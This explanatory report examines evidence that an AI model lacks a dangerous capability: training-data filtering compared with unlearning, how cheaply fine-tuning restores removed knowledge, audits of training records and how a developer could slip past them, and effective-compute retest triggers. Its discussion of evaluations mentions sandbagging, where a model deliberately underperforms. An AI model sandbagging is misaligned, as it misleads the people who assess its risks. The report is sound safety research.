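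*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes Anthropic's work on GRAM as preliminary, and the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they do real tasks. Some dangerous abilities may also be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor a filter can separate them cleanly.

### Filtering and unlearning

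Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model through unlearning, which trains the model to fail on a subject. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on dangerous text toward a random direction while leaving its activations on other text unchanged. Circuit breaking redirects the activations that harmful text produces, and it is the main method O'Brien and colleagues compared with their filter.

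On O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking, an unlearning method, lowered scores more than filtering did. But the filtered models had greater tamper resistance, which is how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a capability that a developer removed or prevented. They remained substantially resistant throughout 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or about 300 million tokens, on the benchmark's biology documents. By the researchers' comparison, this was more than ten times the resistance of existing post-training methods. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to the benchmark quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

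Other experiments found the same weakness in unlearning. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on about half a million tokens, which restored it to nearly the level of a model trained on all the data. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times fewer tokens to undo RMU than to undo token filtering, but only 1.5 times fewer than to undo document filtering. RMU had produced a much higher loss on medical text before fine-tuning. A model's poor initial score therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the knowledge.

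The usual explanation is that unlearning changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in the weights. Evaluators who tested an unlearned model only with prompts could conclude that it lacked a skill that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning would restore. Filtering is better evidence because the model would have to learn the material for the first time. But researchers demonstrate this difference by fine-tuning the model and testing it again, which is a form of elicitation. Repeated failures to produce the capability this way support the assumption that elicitation was sufficient, but they don't rule out success by another method. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might work better than theirs.

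Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt, and unlearning can compensate for this weakness. Adding circuit breaking, an unlearning method, to the filtered models made them fail questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the combinations of filtering and unlearning withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

### Protein models

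The most direct test of filtering as a safeguard has been in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings. Researchers use such models to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations. Developers usually publish the weights, so they can't rely on monitoring users or blocking requests.

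*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering as the safeguard of choice in this field. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3 excluded a large set of viral proteins from the training data of its open version and found that it became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded material, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so they could not measure how much ability the filter had removed.

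Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same design, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data. They tested the models on predicting hidden amino acids, ranking the effects of mutations, and identifying which parts of a folded protein touch.

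Filtering made every model worse at predicting viral sequences, and the effect was larger in bigger models. Researchers score mutation prediction by the correlation between a model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest models, the unfiltered version's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the score of a version trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23. The filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they grew, but more slowly, much as Roland and colleagues found with text.

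At 3 billion parameters, the filter lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124, but the effect varied widely between viral families. Among families with enough test sequences to measure, one accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in letter prediction. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation prediction had worsened, with a drop of 0.342. Two others lost less than 0.02. The unfiltered model had performed best on the most affected family, so the filter had the most performance to remove there. Reporting only the average could suggest that the model had become worse at viruses in general, when the tests could barely detect a change for some families.

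Further training on the excluded data restored the 3-billion-parameter model to the level of its unfiltered counterpart for only $47 to $79 of computing. The cost rose steeply with model size, as restoring the 150-million-parameter model would have cost about a dollar at the same hourly rate. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of recovery could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but many biological models are small.

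The study's cost estimate leaves out the work of finding suitable data, on the grounds that most of it is public. The study trained each model only once, used a single design, and stopped training well before the original ESM-2 models did. Longer training might have widened the gap. An inability claim for an open model of this kind would still fail on persistence, because anyone can retrain the published weights.

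### Why the recovery figures differ

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) makes filtering look weaker still. Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine for a model with about a billion parameters, then fine-tuned the model on papers from PubMed, a medical database. After about 100,000 tokens, it predicted other PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had resisted fine-tuning on about 3,000 times as much text.

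| Study | Subject removed | Largest model | How the researchers measured recovery | Result for filtered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Accuracy on factual questions | Substantial resistance through about 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model's loss | Token filtering took 13 times as much as RMU |
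| Roland and colleagues | Virology and three other subjects | 5 billion | Loss after a fixed 0.5 million tokens | Strong resistance, increasing with size |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Computing needed to match an unfiltered model's scores | 47 to 79 dollars |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | Fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model's loss | About 0.1 million tokens |

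Much of the difference probably comes from how recovery was measured. One hundred thousand tokens is roughly 75,000 words, the length of a short novel. A model is unlikely to learn much medicine from that, but it could learn how medical papers are usually written, and this alone would lower its loss. The unfiltered model it had to match had no such extra training on PubMed. Roland and colleagues reduced a related problem by including general scientific papers in every model's training data, so that a difference in loss would reflect the subject and not the format. Scores on questions about particular facts are harder to improve by imitating a style.

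Glarou and Jaggi's other results support this reading. In addition to filtering, they trained models at intervals during pretraining to predict medical text badly, which raised the fine-tuning needed for recovery from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens. When they continued fine-tuning well after both models had matched the unfiltered model's loss, the model with the extra training still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone. Two models can therefore both count as recovered on one measure and still differ on another.

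Filter strength matters too, because a weak filter leaves only a small gap for fine-tuning to close. In the same experiment, undoing the token filter took 0.23 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than twice as many as undoing the document filter. Medicine is also hard to remove, because health advice appears in many kinds of ordinary writing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise scientific knowledge that appears in few documents. They removed a much narrower subject than medicine, and their strongest filter dropped every document the blocklist flagged.

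The subject also affects how hard it is for an attacker to obtain fine-tuning data. The WMDP benchmarks and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect good fine-tuning data on real weapons to be harder to produce. Attackers face little of this difficulty with protein sequences.

Some of the disagreement is only about units. Three hundred million tokens is not necessarily a greater obstacle than 79 dollars, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the full fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars. They describe such a run as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas *Deep Ignorance* reports that its models resisted it. If the models did resist it, 50 dollars was not enough, and the cost of a successful attack is unknown. The studies also disagree about how model size affects recovery, which took more fine-tuning data in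 larger protein models but slightly less in Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models.

These studies all measure the removal and recovery of a capability by changes in test scores, so they depend on the same assumptions about tasks and relevance as the capability evaluations that filtering is supposed to back up. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, the blocklist, the fine-tuning data and the test questions all come from WMDP-Bio. The filter and every later test could therefore miss a skill that the benchmark omitted, such as the troubleshooting skill discussed earlier, and the model would still count as filtered and tamper-resistant.

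A rising score can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on documents containing deliberately false biology, hoping to make them more ignorant, but the filtered models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions, since false statements were unlikely to have taught them the right answers. Maiwald and colleagues call their own measures proxies too, and note that no benchmark yet connects a change in such scores to an actual biological risk.

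## From missing data to a missing capability

A developer who has filtered a model's training data could try to argue, without relying on test scores, that because the model never saw the dangerous material, it cannot help anyone use it. This argument works only if four claims are all true.

1. The record of the training data is true and complete.
2. The filter removed nearly everything that would teach the capability.
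3. The model could not infer the missing material or acquire it in later training.
4. The harm requires the missing material.

If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, the whole argument has about a 66% chance of holding.

### Checking the record

A provenance record lists the material that went into a model and where it came from. Developers can protect the record by publishing a hash of each file, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. An auditor who later sees the files can recompute the hashes and check whether they match. But a developer could hash a clean dataset and train on a different one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a training ledger of this kind, acknowledges that checking the ledger does not verify that the developer trained the model as recorded.

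Auditors can't settle the question by examining the finished model either. They can use membership inference to estimate from a model's behavior whether its training data included a particular text. But *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites statistical arguments that this method can't reliably confirm or refute that a text was included, particularly for large models.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure by which a developer convinces an auditor that a given dataset produced a given set of weights. The auditor could repeat the training, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues instead ask the developer for the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.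 The auditor then makes three checks.

- The auditor retrains a few segments of the run and sees whether the results match the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because of hardware noise.
- The auditor looks for signs of recent memorization. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than unseen text, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a document d and weights W, the advantage is the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on d. It should peak at the checkpoint just after the developer claims to have used d.
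- The auditor confirms that the starting weights and the order of the data follow from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document would scramble the order, so a dishonest developer can't easily find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

The order check is partly a response to attacks on an earlier scheme called Proof-of-Learning. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that adversaries can forge that scheme's logs using fewer resources than honest training requires. Choi and colleagues tested their methods on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on other models with up to a billion parameters. Excluding the retraining, the new checks added 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

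An inability claim depends on catching data that the developer used but didn't declare, which is what the method does least well. The memorization check works only on documents the auditor has. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added code equal to 5% of a single segment's data, or roughly 25 million tokens. The memorization check missed it, but an unusually large change in the weights revealed the addition, and retraining confirmed it. Choi and colleagues concede that they would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

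In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address this weakness by collecting evidence during training. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights and the data at every update, links each entry cryptographically to the one before, and replays a random sample of updates to check whether the declared data produces the recorded result. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the main performance tests, training took at most 19% longer. Replaying 1% of updates caught nearly all additions, removals and substitutions large enough to poison a model.

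Liu and Sharma spread those changes evenly over the run. A developer who concentrated the hidden data in fewer updates would be less likely to be caught. If each update has an independent 1% chance of being replayed, a developer who alters 300 updates has a 5% chance of escaping detection, while one who alters ten has a 90% chance. In the GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues, ten updates used about five million tokens. Replaying more updates would help but take more compute. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot forge the behavior of a sealed program running on its own machines.

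Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an auditor verify that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training update used the declared data and weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, however, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider this too computationally demanding for the full training of large language models. They instead prove how well a fixed model performs on text the auditor selects. This takes much less computation, but it amounts to a capability evaluation with a cryptographic guarantee, so it provides no evidence about the training data.

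ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), comes closer to supporting an inability claim. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that training on the dataset produced the model, and later answers an auditor's queries about both. In principle, an auditor could use these queries to run a different filter over a secret corpus, so the check would depend less on the developer's idea of what is dangerous.

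| What the developer provides | What an outside auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The finished model | Very little about its training data |
| A hashed record of the data | That nobody has changed the record since, but not that training followed it |
| Data, code and checkpoints | Selected parts of the run, and large undeclared additions |
| A record made by special software during training | A random sample of updates, and whether the run used a particular passage |

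The last of these comes closest to verifying that data is absent, but the auditor has to know which passages to ask about, and the check can miss paraphrases because their hashes differ. Liu and Sharma describe their system as the first to work at the billion-parameter scale with practical overheads. Frontier models are far larger, and for now outsiders mostly have to rely on what frontier developers say about their training data.

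### What the filter leaves behind

Even a complete record may list dangerous material that the filter failed to remove. A filter's recall is the share of relevant material it removes. Suppose 0.1% of a 500-billion-token corpus, or 500 million tokens, is relevant to the dangerous capability. A filter with 99% recall leaves five million relevant tokens, about as much text as fifty short novels. Raising recall to 99.9% reduces this to five novels. The remainder also grows with the corpus. If 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus were relevant, a filter with 99% recall would leave 150 million relevant tokens.

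Five million tokens may not be enough to teach a dangerous capability. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning on sixty times as much text, all of it about biology. However, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning a finished model on a subject may teach it less than including the same material from the start. Rathi and Radford also note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional snippets in English documents.

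Developers can improve recall by accepting more false alarms. In the example corpus, a filter that wrongly removed 1% of the harmless text would discard about five billion harmless tokens, ten for every relevant one, but shrink the corpus by only about 1%. A filter for a rare subject can therefore be very imprecise without removing much of the corpus. The loss matters more when the harmless text removed is mostly from a neighboring subject that users need, such as ordinary virology.

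Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their machine-made labels 11% of the time. A filter that missed 11% of the relevant tokens in the example corpus would leave 55 million in place. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels to simulate a worse classifier, even a small increase in errors made the filter significantly less effective. Setting the classifier to remove more text partly compensated for the errors but also weakened the model in other subjects.

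Errors concentrated in one topic are worse than random errors, which leave a little text on every topic. Suppose that 1% of the relevant text is about troubleshooting experiments, and the filter misses all of it but removes the rest. Its recall is still 99%, but the five million remaining tokens all teach the same skill. A developer should therefore report recall separately for each part of the threat model, since an average can hide a topic that the filter missed entirely.

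Measured recall also depends on who decided what was relevant. If the labels omit another 100 million tokens of useful laboratory advice, the filter's measured recall is 99% but its true recall is 82.5%. A better classifier would not correct this, because it would learn from the same labels. The evaluations would not reveal the omission either if the developer based them on the same threat model as the labels, which *Deep Ignorance* did.

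Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that removing a capability through its data requires finding almost all the data that produces it, and that tracing capabilities to particular data is an unsolved problem. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about their classifier, which looks for medical knowledge and could miss text that improves medical ability without containing such knowledge. People reading a corpus can't tell what a model will learn from a document, even though they can usually tell what the document is about.

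### Inferring what the data leaves out

A model might also work out a fact that no training document states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and one of five places identified only by codes such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, and no statement revealed what a code stood for. The model correctly named the city behind a code, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average. It could also often identify the local food, which required a further step.

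In another task, the models were fine-tuned on the results of individual coin flips and then had to judge how biased each coin was. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. By comparing the probabilities that the fine-tuned models assigned to the two answers, the researchers could tell which coin each model had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4. No single flip reveals the bias, so a filter that judged documents one at a time would have had no basis for removing any of them.

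GPT-3.5 essentially failed the city and coin tasks when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. This suggests that the fine-tuned model had inferred the answers during training and was not working them out when asked. An auditor who read the data and watched the model answer might never see it make the connection.

These results are weaker evidence against filtering than they first appear. The model already knew a great deal about Paris from its original training and only had to connect a new code to that knowledge. An effective filter would remove the equivalent knowledge about a dangerous subject, leaving the model nothing to connect hints to. The researchers also supplied thousands of examples that all pointed to the same few facts, whereas hints in an ordinary corpus would be scattered among irrelevant documents. In the function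 task, the models could state rules they are less likely to have seen before, such as "add 883", but these rules are still simple.

Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in safety-relevant contexts. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) tested whether models can combine facts from training into new knowledge and found that their ability to do so is limited. Both studies tested models that are now well over two years old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, although the two models may differ in more than size.

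The models in *Connecting the Dots* also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that can reason at length can more easily work out the missing fact by recalling the harmless facts one by one and deriving it from them. This depends less on hidden inference during training and more on general reasoning ability, which developers are trying to improve. Filtering is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks arbitrary facts, such as an experimental result that nobody could deduce, than that it lacks facts that follow from textbook principles.

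### Later training and other models

Developers train models in several stages, so a clean initial corpus doesn't ensure that the data used in later stages is clean. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data, such as exercises and worked solutions. If the existing model learned from unfiltered data, its outputs may contain the knowledge that the developer removed from the new model's corpus. A provenance record that lists "synthetic biology exercises" is incomplete unless it also identifies the model that wrote them and the data that model learned from.

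Filtering the teacher's outputs would remove dangerous statements but might not remove everything the teacher passes on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy also came to prefer owls. In a small experiment with image classifiers, a student with the same initial weights as its teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits. It had trained only on the teacher's responses to random noise, and only on outputs that did not correspond to any digit.

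The digit experiment matters most for an inability claim because the student model acquired a skill, not just a preference. But the effect generally depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched weights. A developer who trains a model on filtered data from a fresh initialization would therefore face much less risk of this kind of transfer, though a teacher could still pass on knowledge in plain text. The transfer of a preference for owls through lists of numbers does not show that such lists can teach a model virology.

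Distillation can also help keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment in which a new model distilled from a teacher that had unlearned a subject performed like a model trained only on harmless data. The record of the teacher's training and modification therefore matters as much as the text it produces.

Reinforcement learning is harder to audit because the model generates much of the data itself. It attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. A model that practices repairing faulty software can become better at finding faults without reading any documents about attacking computers. An auditor would need a record of the tasks, tools and scoring rules, and would have to judge which skills they reward.

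Verification is also less developed for reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues' protocol does not apply because the model generates data during training, so the developer cannot fix the dataset in advance. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out that an intact, replayable log shows that each recorded step could have occurred in the training environment, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it. Outsourced fine-tuning is easier to check. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the company doing the training seals its checkpoints before a random draw determines which steps the auditor will repeat. However, the tested version does not prove which documents are in the dataset.

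### Knowledge and skill

Even if the record of the training data is accurate and the filter was effective, the model might still be able to cause the harm without the missing material. The argument from missing data works best for knowledge-bound capabilities, which depend on particular facts that appear in few documents. It is weaker for skill-bound capabilities, which depend on a general competence that a model can learn from many ordinary sources.

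O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data does not work for propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic. Skill at cyberattack can also develop without a small set of special documents, although it is not a propensity.

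To find a vulnerability, an attacker has to read unfamiliar code, predict how it will behave with strange inputs, and notice a missing check. Programmers do the same when they debug. If a developer removed published exploits and hacking tutorials from the training data, the model would probably know fewer named techniques, but it would still learn how software goes wrong from millions of bug reports, code reviews and corrected programs. Removing those as well would make the model a poor programming assistant. So if a model programs well, the absence of hacking material from its training data is weak evidence that it cannot attack computer systems.

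Biological weapons are a mixed case, because some steps may depend on rare facts and others on skills such as troubleshooting. If the filter removes one indispensable fact, and neither the model nor the attacker can get it elsewhere, the model's skills won't complete the attack, even if the filter leaves everything else in place.

An attacker can often find the material that was filtered out of the training data, since it comes largely from the public internet, and put it in the prompt. The filter still helps against novices, who may not know what to look for or which of several papers to trust, but it offers much less protection against an expert who already has the documents. A claim based on missing data should therefore specify the attacker as well as the subject, and say whether the model has a search tool.

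### Independence from the evaluations

The argument from data has an advantage over capability evaluations when a model underperforms. As the earlier sandbagging example showed, a verified record of what went into training does not depend on the model's cooperation, the quality of a prompt, or the number of attempts. The argument loses this independence if the developer's only evidence that the filter worked is that the filtered model failed a test.

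| Assumption behind the evaluations | Whether the argument from data also needs it |
|---|---|
| Threat coverage | Yes. The developer filters only for dangers that someone has listed. |
| Task coverage | Partly. Removing a whole subject also affects tasks that nobody tested, but a narrow filter may not. |
| Task relevance | In another form. The developer must assume that the harm requires the removed knowledge. |
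| Sufficient elicitation | No, unless the developer relies on tests to show that the filter worked. |
| Threshold placement | Yes. Someone must decide how much remaining material is too much. |
| Persistence | Yes. Later training, a search tool or a user can supply what the filter removed. |

Suppose evaluations miss a dangerous capability 10% of the time, half because of poor elicitation or sandbagging and half because the developer defined the danger wrongly. A data record that gives a warning in 60% of the elicitation or sandbagging failures, but in none of the definition failures, would reduce the combined miss rate to 7%. With the 20% prior used earlier and no false alarms, the probability that the capability is present would fall from 2.4% to 1.7%. If the developer filtered broadly enough that the data evidence was also right in half the cases where the definition was wrong, the miss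 rate would be 4.5% and the probability 1.1%. Most of that improvement comes from removing more data than the threat model requires, which also makes the model less useful.

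## Compute margins: effective compute as a sign that a model is below a threshold

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Suppose a developer has thoroughly tested one model and found it too weak to cause a stated harm. A new model trained with only a little more compute should be only a little more capable, so the developer can argue that it is still below the capability threshold and doesn't need the full set of tests.

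This argument works only if the tested model was below the threshold and the new model's improvement over it is smaller than the gap that remained. Both the improvement and the gap are hard to measure without capability evaluations.

### Raw and effective compute

Raw training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model, it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

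Two models can differ in raw compute and still be about equally capable, as this invented example shows.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Raw compute relative to A | Effective compute relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1x | 1x |
| B | 33 billion | 18 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3x | About 1x |
| C | 300 billion | 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9x | 9x |

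Model B is smaller than A and trained on far more text. Developers build such models because they are cheaper to run. By common scaling estimates, B would perform about as well as A, although its training took three times as many operations. Suppose the developer tests B in full and makes it the new baseline. Model C has three times B's raw compute, so a rule that required retesting at four times the raw compute would exempt it. But C has about nine times B's effective compute, so it would need retesting if the same fourfold threshold applied to effective compute.

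Anthropic defined effective compute in version 2.2 of its policy. A pretrained model has K times the effective compute of a baseline model if it performs as well on relevant tasks as the baseline would have with K times the training compute. For example, a better training method could give a new model 5x effective compute even if its training took no more operations. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

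The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) describes effective compute as a single metric that combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute, using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to how performance changed in earlier training runs. To calculate effective compute from these inputs, a developer needs to know how much the model's training methods improve performance. For a new method, that requires measuring the performance of models trained with it.

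### Retest triggers

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had comprehensively tested. A model met this standard if it had at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

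OpenAI promised in 2023 to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", according to a summary that thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes. Google aimed to evaluate its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that a 6x increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

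How long these margins last depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic roughly estimated that the effective compute of the most capable models grew 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. This estimate multiplies a factor of 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms, and an informally estimated 3 for improvements after pretraining.

| Trigger | Time to reach it at 35x a year | Rise in score on a test that gains 10 points per tenfold compute |
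|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.3 months | 3.0 points |
| 4x (Anthropic, 2025) | 4.7 months | 6.0 points |
| 6x (Google, 2024) | 6.0 months | 7.8 points |

A model could also stay just below both of Anthropic's triggers. If improvements after pretraining increase effective compute 3x a year, six months of them increase it about 1.7x. With a fourfold gain in pretraining, the total increase is nearly 7x.

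A trigger for retesting is safe only if the tested model was at least as far from danger as the trigger allows training to go, and Google's first version ties the two together. Its early warning evaluations are tests that Google is confident a model will pass before it comes within 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. If a model fails them, the developer can train up to the next 6x step before testing again. This is sound if the tests do give that much warning. To establish that they do, the developer must know how scores on the tests relate to the dangerous capability, which is the assumption of task relevance.

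Anthropic's policy similarly used to require a full retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and a sixfold buffer between the previous model and the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the retest trigger but replaced the numerical buffer with informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation would improve the test results before the next round.

SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that a 4x trigger is too loose. It cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, can emerge fully over a fivefold increase in compute. SaferAI infers that a model's risk profile could change over a threefold increase or less, so it prefers OpenAI's 2x. The example doesn't show that any dangerous capability emerges so abruptly, but even one abrupt rise is a reason to ask for evidence that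 the capability in question rises gradually with compute, as a margin argument assumes.

Compute multiples are less prominent in later frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a separate public risk analysis when the company releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analyzed, but it attaches no multiple to that phrase. The changelog mentions 4x only in its October 2024 entry, and its February 2026 entry for version 3.0 calls the new policy a "comprehensive rewrite." Anthropic now also publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, however much compute they used. These reports partly make up for the missing number, because a model just under a trigger can no longer go unexamined indefinitely.

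OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for more frequent testing because advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". A trigger that counts compute during a training run would miss such improvements. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows that the framework had reached version 3.1 by April 2026, so the 6x figure comes from an early version and may not be a current commitment.

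### Measuring the distance with the same tests

Effective compute is defined by performance, so a developer has to measure a new model's performance to calculate it. Suppose scores on a test rise by b points for every tenfold increase in the baseline's training compute. If a new model scores ΔS points higher than the baseline, its effective compute relative to the baseline is

K = 10^(ΔS / b).

With b = 10, a model that scores 7 points higher has 10^0.7, or about 5x, the effective compute. That exceeds a 4x trigger, so the developer runs the full evaluations. If the evaluators prompt the same model badly and miss 3 of the 7 points, the measured gain is 4 points and K is 10^0.4, or about 2.5x. The developer then concludes that no further testing is necessary. Poor elicitation can therefore prevent the full evaluations from being run, as well as weaken them when they are.

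Effective compute is more robust than a single score because the formula uses the difference between two scores. If poor prompting lowers both scores by 3 points, the error cancels out. But evaluators have had longer to learn how to get the best out of the older model, so they are more likely to under-elicit the new one. Sandbagging would not cancel out either if only the new model were capable enough to do it.

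Sampling error can also be as large as the margin. If both models score near 50% on a 500-question test and the errors in their scores are independent, the difference between the scores has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. In this example, that is the whole distance from the baseline to a 4x trigger. Giving both models the same questions or using a much longer test reduces the error.

Anthropic's plan to track effective compute during pretraining may avoid some of these difficulties. If the measure is loss on held-out text, evaluators can calculate it very precisely and don't have to find a good prompt. A model early in training is also unlikely to be sandbagging. But loss on coding and science text is an even less direct measure of the ability to carry out a real attack than a score on a proxy task. For example, the troubleshooting model described earlier might have an unremarkable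 loss on a general science dataset. An error in the threat model could also affect the choice of datasets.

A single multiple of effective compute also averages over different domains. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) notes that domains don't necessarily improve at the same rate, so its procedures apply when the risk in any one category rises. A model that improved a great deal in virology but not at all in most other subjects could still average well under 4x.

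Even a perfectly measured compute margin can't make a developer more confident in the new model's inability than in the old one's. If the evaluations of the old model missed a dangerous capability, the new model presumably has it too. Suppose there is a 2.4% chance that the old model has the capability, as there was after a single reassuring evaluation in the earlier example. If there is also a 1% chance that the new model crosses the threshold within the permitted margin, the chance that the new model has the capability is about 3.4%.

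### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In June 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed its previous best model, Claude 3 Opus. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the new model solved 64% of problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Opus. It also states that the new model did not reach the 4x effective compute threshold for the full evaluation protocol.

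The coding test was fairly realistic. Anthropic took real changes that programmers had submitted to open-source projects, each typically affecting three or four files, and asked the model to fix the same bug or add the same feature. The model could write and run code and correct its own mistakes. A solution counted only if it passed the project's tests, which the model could not see.

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gain in points |
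|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coding test | 38% | 64% | 26 |
| Competition-style mathematics (MATH) | 60.1% | 71.1% | 11 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 50.4% | 59.4% | 9 |
| Short programming exercises (HumanEval) | 84.9% | 92.0% | 7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, five examples in the prompt) | 86.8% | 88.7% | 2 |

The estimate of effective compute depends heavily on which of these rows a developer uses. The older model had already scored about 87% on general knowledge, which left little room for improvement. A developer who relied on that test would see almost no progress, but one who relied on the coding test would see a great deal.

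The addendum does not give the multiple or explain how Anthropic calculated it, but the formula above makes it unlikely that the coding test was the main measure. For a 26-point gain to represent less than 4x effective compute, scores would have to rise by more than 43 points per tenfold increase in compute. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the previous family, scored 17% on the same test. At 43 points per tenfold increase, the 21-point lead of Opus, the largest model in that family, would represent only about 3x Haiku's effective compute, which is implausibly little. This check is rough because it assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

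Better training after pretraining is a likely explanation. Anthropic describes the gains in risk-related areas as consistent with the "incremental training and elicitation techniques" it had applied. An effective-compute measure based on pretrained models would miss those gains. The policy's time-based trigger was meant to catch them, but it measures how long developers have worked on a model rather than how much the model has improved.

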